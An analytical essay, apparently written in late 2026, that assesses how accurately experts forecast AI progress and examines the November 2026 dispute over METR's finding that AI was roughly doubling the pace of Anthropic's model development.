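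The programming result is less certain than it looks because the test was small. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five while the previous leading models had solved one each. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Todd reports that AI reached 53% by the end of 2025, which would be only eight of the 15 problems.

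For the time horizon, panelists seem to have extended the long-run trend. The best system had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or about seven months each. METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Yet the median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, which implies a doubling time of about three years after 2026. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037.

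The forecast for AI-assisted work was probably too low because the institute had shown panelists a low starting figure, 2% for late 2024. The economists who produced that figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The 4% forecast therefore meant that use would double. If the 5.7% comes from the same revised series, use grew by about 40% from the 4.1% midpoint, more slowly than panelists expected.

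Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's figures support ranking experts above the public, but are less clear about how experts compare with superforecasters. The two groups made similar forecasts for FrontierMath, and superforecasters were more accurate on the eight-hour horizon. Todd's own forecasts were mostly closer than the typical panelist's. He predicted 97% on FrontierMath for 2030 and a six-hour horizon for the end of 2026, but his 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro was also far too low.

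In a separate survey that Epoch AI described, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. But the same group underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. Todd reports that the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in late 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind.

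LEAP's experts expected it sooner. In *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November AI helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used in 2014 as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule.

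A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030, spread evenly over the years, gives about 4% to the first year. A forecaster in late 2024 whose median was 2054, and who thought an unsolved problem was equally likely to be solved in any year, would also have given about 4% to the period up to September 2026. Both forecasts made a solution this early unlikely, and if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, two famous problems were solved within about two months.

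Murphy and colleagues summarise the written reasons panelists gave for low forecasts. One mathematician argued that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Others thought language models could only reproduce patterns in text, or that there were too few detailed human proofs to train them on. Some doubted that companies cared enough about mathematics to keep improving their models at it. Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

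Some of the optimists had noticed why mathematics might be different. A computer can often check a mathematical answer, so a system can practise on enormous numbers of problems and learn from its successes without human proofs to copy. A company can also run thousands of attempts at once, so the time people spend on a problem is a poor guide to how long AI will take. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributed.

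Forecasters may also have focused too much on how hard a typical Millennium problem is. The question required AI to solve only one of the six that remained. If each had a 10% chance of being solved by 2030, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be solved was 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

Forecasters who deferred to authorities could have been led either way. Many of the optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. At least one sceptic cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said that June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of them. The DeepMind head was nearly right about the timing if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which came 20 months after he spoke, is correct. A panelist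 who couldn't inspect DeepMind's work had little basis for choosing between a company with a commercial interest and a mathematician who couldn't inspect the work either.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot produce new ideas. They are weaker evidence about when AI will do most jobs, because few jobs produce work that can be checked so easily and reliably.

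### Two mistakes about trends

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes. The first was placing his forecasts about halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. Take the doubling times for METR's time horizons that Redwood Research gave in August 2025, which were about 210 days over the long run and 135 days that year. Starting from a horizon of one hour, two years of progress gives:

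- 11 hours if the horizon doubles every 210 days
- 19 hours if it doubles every 172 days, halfway between the two
- 42 hours if it doubles every 135 days

The compromise seems cautious, but it is less than half the correct answer if the faster trend continues.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the best system had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new system, though with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

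A compromise between two trends can be reasonable. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and a forecaster who thought the two trends equally likely was right to put their median between them. They should also have given a range wide enough to include both, as Cotra did with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

Todd's second mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps the same pace on a logarithmic scale, it doubles every six months. A system at 10% should reach 20% six months later, not the 12% you get by adding two percentage points.

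A score cannot keep doubling past 100%, so forecasters often extrapolate the odds instead, which are the score divided by (1 − score). The choice matters for FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. That is a gain of 1.8 percentage points a month, or a 22-fold increase in the odds over ten months.

| | End of 2025 | September 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
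| Straight line | 34% | 50% | 78% |
| Steady growth in the odds | 77% | 98% | Over 99% |
| LEAP's median expert | 31% | – | 55% |
| Actual best score | 41% | 94% | – |

The straight line was closer to the observed result for 2025, but the odds method was much closer for September 2026. Neither would have been reliable throughout, so forecasts still need wide ranges even when they use a logarithmic scale.

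The median LEAP expert's forecast for the end of 2027 was below even the straight line, so Todd's second mistake cannot fully explain the panel's low forecasts. Many forecasters who gave low numbers said the fastest progress was over and scores would level off. They were right that test scores follow an S-shaped curve, but a score of 19% was still far from the point where the curve levels off. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament had also failed to beat a simple trend rule.

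### Correct forecasts and overestimates

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd counts this as correct. Some of them may have expected this because they thought AI would improve slowly, which was wrong. One panelist made a better argument, predicting bottlenecks because speeding up some parts of the economy makes the slow parts matter more. That argument allows for fast progress in AI and slow change elsewhere.

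The panel's main forecast about jobs is still unresolved. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

Company leaders made the clearest overestimates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code that year. The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so their success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

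Todd suggests that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction fits this rule if it is limited to his own company, where Claude wrote more than 90% of new code in September 2026, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae reported. But Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and leaders have made few predictions precise enough to test it.

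The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own median revenue forecast, $225 billion for all the leading companies combined by the end of the year, may prove too high.

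### From 18 months to several decades

These results overlap heavily because better language models raised the scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened the time horizon and brought in customers. Six forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for correlated errors. Someone who counted six separate failures would be far too confident that forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress.

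Scoring forecasts before their target date can also reveal only the ones that were too low. Once AI passes 75% on FrontierMath in 2026, a forecast of 75% for 2030 is already too low, but nobody can show that a forecast for 2030 was too high until that year. Forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their errors were smaller.

Test scores may also rise faster than AI's usefulness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's time horizon with OpenAI's and Google's figures on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would lengthen the delay.

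Eighteen months of results can't settle whether the panel's AGI date of 2050 is too late. Murphy and colleagues plan to compare panelists' short-range accuracy with their long-range beliefs, but in the 2022 tournament the more accurate forecasters held much the same views about the distant future as everyone else. How much a forecaster should revise a long-range date depends on the reasons for it. Someone who expected AGI late because they thought language models would fail at original mathematics has lost the main reason for that view. The results are much weaker evidence against doubts about AI's ability to do messy work, where no computer can check the answer.

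## November 2026: a sudden shortening of timelines and the dispute over it

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier, some by years. Most cited METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was doing more of the research. Critics mostly accepted the measurement but disputed the cause of the speedup and doubted that it showed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was close.

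### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

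The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

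METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. The public evidence alone gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which includes almost no acceleration, so a reader who is confident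 in a doubling is partly relying on METR's judgment.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR disagreed with the company again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

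### Turning the speed-up into a date

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

AI capabilities grow through more training computation and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and computation stays on its old trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms supplied two thirds of the earlier growth, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

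Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling progress through labour alone takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimated that AI must be making researchers about ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had put the figure at about 12.

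Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. (Taking 80% of METR's extra 90% gives about the same figure.) This speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

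They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive, in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress towards superhuman research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
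| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters who wrote the update now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028.

The dates in the table fall within about a year and a half of each other, but the methods are far from independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and METR's estimate was the biggest influence on the group. If Anthropic's year was unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

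The last method also assumes that the 1.7 is correct. Suppose the August model was right that a speed-up that large had a 4% chance, and METR was four times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise the odds from 4:96 to 16:96, a probability of about 14%, so someone who fully trusted the model should have concluded that METR was probably mistaken. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that the model was wrong. Their conclusion is reasonable, given the flaws they had already found in earlier versions, but the February date comes from the same model, which makes it hard to rely on.

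### Who moved, and on what evidence

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Even odds of a SAR before 2029 | SAR likely in 2027 |
| Lifland | Even odds of an automated coder (AC) by January 2030 | SAR likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel, a forecasting group | Superhuman AI in 2031 | About 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | Superintelligence at least most of a decade away | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
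| Paul Christiano | – | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government |

A SAR must also pass the AC test, so Lifland's date for a SAR moved by at least two years. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported Sentinel's change.

Only the METR staff who worked at Anthropic had seen the redacted evidence. Cotra relied on METR's conclusions and on figures from Anthropic, as did Lifland and his colleagues. They also discussed the subject with each other. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay four days before Lifland and his colleagues published their forecast.

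Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites METR too. Separately, he had watched AI advance rapidly in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and thought the same could happen in AI research. He also credits three months of debates with other people, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped him with the essay. His new date therefore reflects new evidence, other people's arguments and possibly some deference, and even he may not know how much each contributed.

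Christiano was among the people respondents in Clarke's 2022 survey most often deferred to. He had recently joined OpenAI's board, although Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen. His role might give him better information than outsiders have, but a listener cannot tell how much of his estimate depends on that information. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his own timelines when he heard the interview. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that it pushed him further, and that Christiano's standing in the field gives his words considerable weight. Because Häggström is openly deferring to Christiano, anyone who already counts Christiano's view should give Häggström's little extra weight.

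### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On 22 November a second company, OpenAI, published data that most of these forecasters had not seen when they changed their forecasts. It reported the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

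*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that AI as a whole was improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. When the earlier rate is that close to zero, even an ordinary recovery can look like a huge acceleration. OpenAI's models still improved greatly in those years, mainly through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

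Another explanation doesn't involve AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the loss should fall quickly for a while and then more slowly again.

The measurement may also be partly at fault. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample was small, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since suggested that differences in how well models use additional output may explain why the loss broke from its trend when broader capability scores did not.

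Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The OpenAI data are therefore good evidence that pretraining had started to improve quickly again, but only weak support for METR's claim about the role of AI.

### Tadepalli's objections

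Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. He changed his mind within weeks, and *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives five reasons.

He argues first that faster AI research is not evidence that superintelligence will follow quickly. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI may automate AI research, but they doubt that such an AI could soon master every other field, because it might need data that only slow, real-world work can provide. METR did not study this step from automating AI research to mastering other fields. The objection therefore weakens the TED-AI forecast but does not affect the SAR forecast. For example, someone who gives a 70% chance to a SAR in 2027 and 50% to TED-AI by the end of that year must think that TED-AI has about a 71% chance of following a SAR within months.

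His strongest objection concerns computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased it, because researchers who work faster have more ideas to test. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

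Doubling research computing power multiplies progress by 2^0.45, or 1.37, the same effect as increasing labour 1.76-fold. If Anthropic had twice as much research computing power as its old trend implied, a result that seemed to require researchers to work seven times as fast would require them to work only four times as fast. In a follow-up on 28 November, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculated that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra computing power is included.

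Part of that disagreement is about how to attribute progress. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, the resulting progress is still partly due to AI. But the distinction matters for a forecast because a company can't keep increasing its research computing power faster than its total computing power for long. Acceleration from that source should therefore fade, while acceleration from better AI could lead to further acceleration.

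Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. The 12-fold figure came from polls that employees answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. He had shown that a seven-fold speed-up of researchers was enough to explain a 1.6-fold gain in overall progress, but later decided that seven was implausible. A speed-up that large would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental computing power, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI models. The 98% figure follows if output grows with the square root of headcount, since working seven times as fast is then equivalent to having 49 times as many people.

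OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under Greenblatt's model, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, enough to raise overall progress by 10–12%. But this leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably larger. He suspects that asking people for a multiple encourages high answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

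Other estimates also vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Evidence | Estimated effect of AI on people's work |
|---|---|
| Polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 times as fast |
| Cotra's calculation from METR's assessment | About 10 times as fast |
| METR's survey, May 2026 | 3 times as fast, but 1.4 to 2 times as valuable |
| Thomas Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code output, July 2026 | More than 2 times as productive |
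| Tadepalli's calculation from OpenAI's survey | 1.3 times as fast as with GPT-5.2 |

METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt the size of the figures reported in its own survey. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed each line was as good as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. If staff were only twice as productive, Cotra's reasoning could not explain a doubling of overall progress, and something else must have contributed.

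As further evidence, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind. Many people, including him, had stopped counting it among the leaders because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead by using better internal models for research. Then Google's Gemini 4 models did very well on public tests. If AI help with research were decisive, a company with weaker AI should not have caught up. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google may still be behind on unreleased models, and its own AI may have sped up its research too.

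Finally, Tadepalli finds people's updates suspiciously asymmetric. Some people posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill. Careful forecasters should move their dates later when they learn about the OpenAI survey or Google's recovery, just as they moved them earlier after METR's assessment. The AI Futures Project has a fairly good record of updating in both directions. In 2025 it moved its dates later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier. That record doesn't rule out an overreaction in a particular week.

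### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Anthropic's scores may have sped up because the company benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. If help from AI had added a second acceleration, the leading edge of AI should have sped up twice. It did not, and each company sped up only once.

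This would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, but it would not rule out a contribution from AI. METR had also seen evidence about causes that nostalgebraist had not seen.

A large new model could also have made the trend look steeper. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found a good fit with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, had suggested that such a jump might be temporary if it came from an unusually large training run. It also raised the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal tests, which would inflate their scores.

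### Scepticism about speed and scale

In September, Ramez Naam found that time horizons on METR's tests were far longer than those on work inside AI companies, and that the gap was growing. This bears on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which relied on tests of well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how closely those tests tracked wider ability. If Naam is right, real capability had sped up by less than the index suggests. But METR had also seen internal evidence, so the objection applies mainly to what outsiders can conclude.

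In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) accepts that AI is improving quickly and could in principle do anything people can, but doubts that it will transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that changes this large and fast are rare, so a forecaster should start from a low probability. He thinks the sceptics' arguments count against the predicted speed and scale of change but not its direction, and grants that none of them is decisive.

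Davidson's calendar-year formula shows how much a forecast can depend on a low starting probability. With his central value of 1/300, the formula gives AGI a 1-in-371 chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to even odds would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 370. One redacted assessment of one company could hardly supply that alone, but the evidence also includes every capability AI has gained since 1956.

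Some critics base their objections on their own experience with AI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. He agreed that AI's inability to learn on the job limits its usefulness, and that GPT-6 could not automate all office work. But his forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research first, so AI's current failures in offices count against the forecast only if AI research requires the same missing abilities.

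The gap between informed people was smaller than the dispute might suggest. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a little over four would raise Erdil's estimate above 50% too. Erdil's median date for full automation was still 2040.

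### Were people correcting an old mistake?

Mowshowitz thought most of the changes were in the right direction but late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what people had expected METR to find. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that others were now overcorrecting.

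There had been other signs. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In October Todd showed that most forecasters had been underestimating AI for 18 months.

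Still, people had a reason to wait for an independent check, because Anthropic was reporting on itself and METR had criticised the company's evidence in May. Such a check was new information even for someone who had read all of Anthropic's statements.

Forecasters waiting for METR's check should already have taken into account what it might show. Suppose that in October someone would have put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at 55% if METR confirmed Anthropic's account, and at 10% if it didn't. If they thought confirmation was as likely as not, their forecast should already have been 32.5%. A jump from 10% to 55% in November would mean that their October forecast had been too low, even if 55% was right in November.

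In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that Greenblatt would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as fast in everything they did. At the time, he thought such a speedup very unlikely. Because he stated this condition in advance, readers can judge whether a later change in his forecast follows from it.

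### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anthropic's next year of scores will help show what caused the acceleration. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index was rising by about 29 points a year. If AI's help compounds, the gain in the year to October 2027 should be clearly larger. If the acceleration came from reasoning training or a single large model, the gain should be about 29 points or less. But scores on Anthropic's tests are close to the maximum, which could hide a real acceleration. Figures for the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments would test Tadepalli's argument more directly, and the company could release them now.

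Whether a SAR arrives in 2027 will be less informative than many people expect. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. Its arrival would favour the first forecaster by 6 to 1, but its absence would favour the second by only 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1. Neither result would show why people changed their minds in November.

Dated forecasts are better for working out why people changed their timelines. If people were correcting an old mistake, those who had ignored Anthropic's earlier statements should have changed their forecasts most, and those who had followed the statements closely should have changed theirs little, as Mowshowitz says he did. If people were responding soundly to new data, they should have changed their forecasts soon after METR's assessment, even without knowing what their colleagues thought, and somewhat reversed the change if they found Tadepalli's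 objections convincing. In an information cascade, people would have changed their forecasts mainly after a respected person announced a new date, and few could explain their own date without citing someone else's.

The Forecasting Research Institute could look for these patterns in its monthly expert panel, especially among members with no ties to the AI safety community. It could also give half the panel METR's assessment alone and the other half the assessment plus the new dates from Kokotajlo, Christiano and Patel. Any extra change in the second group's forecasts would measure how much those dates influence people who have already seen the evidence.
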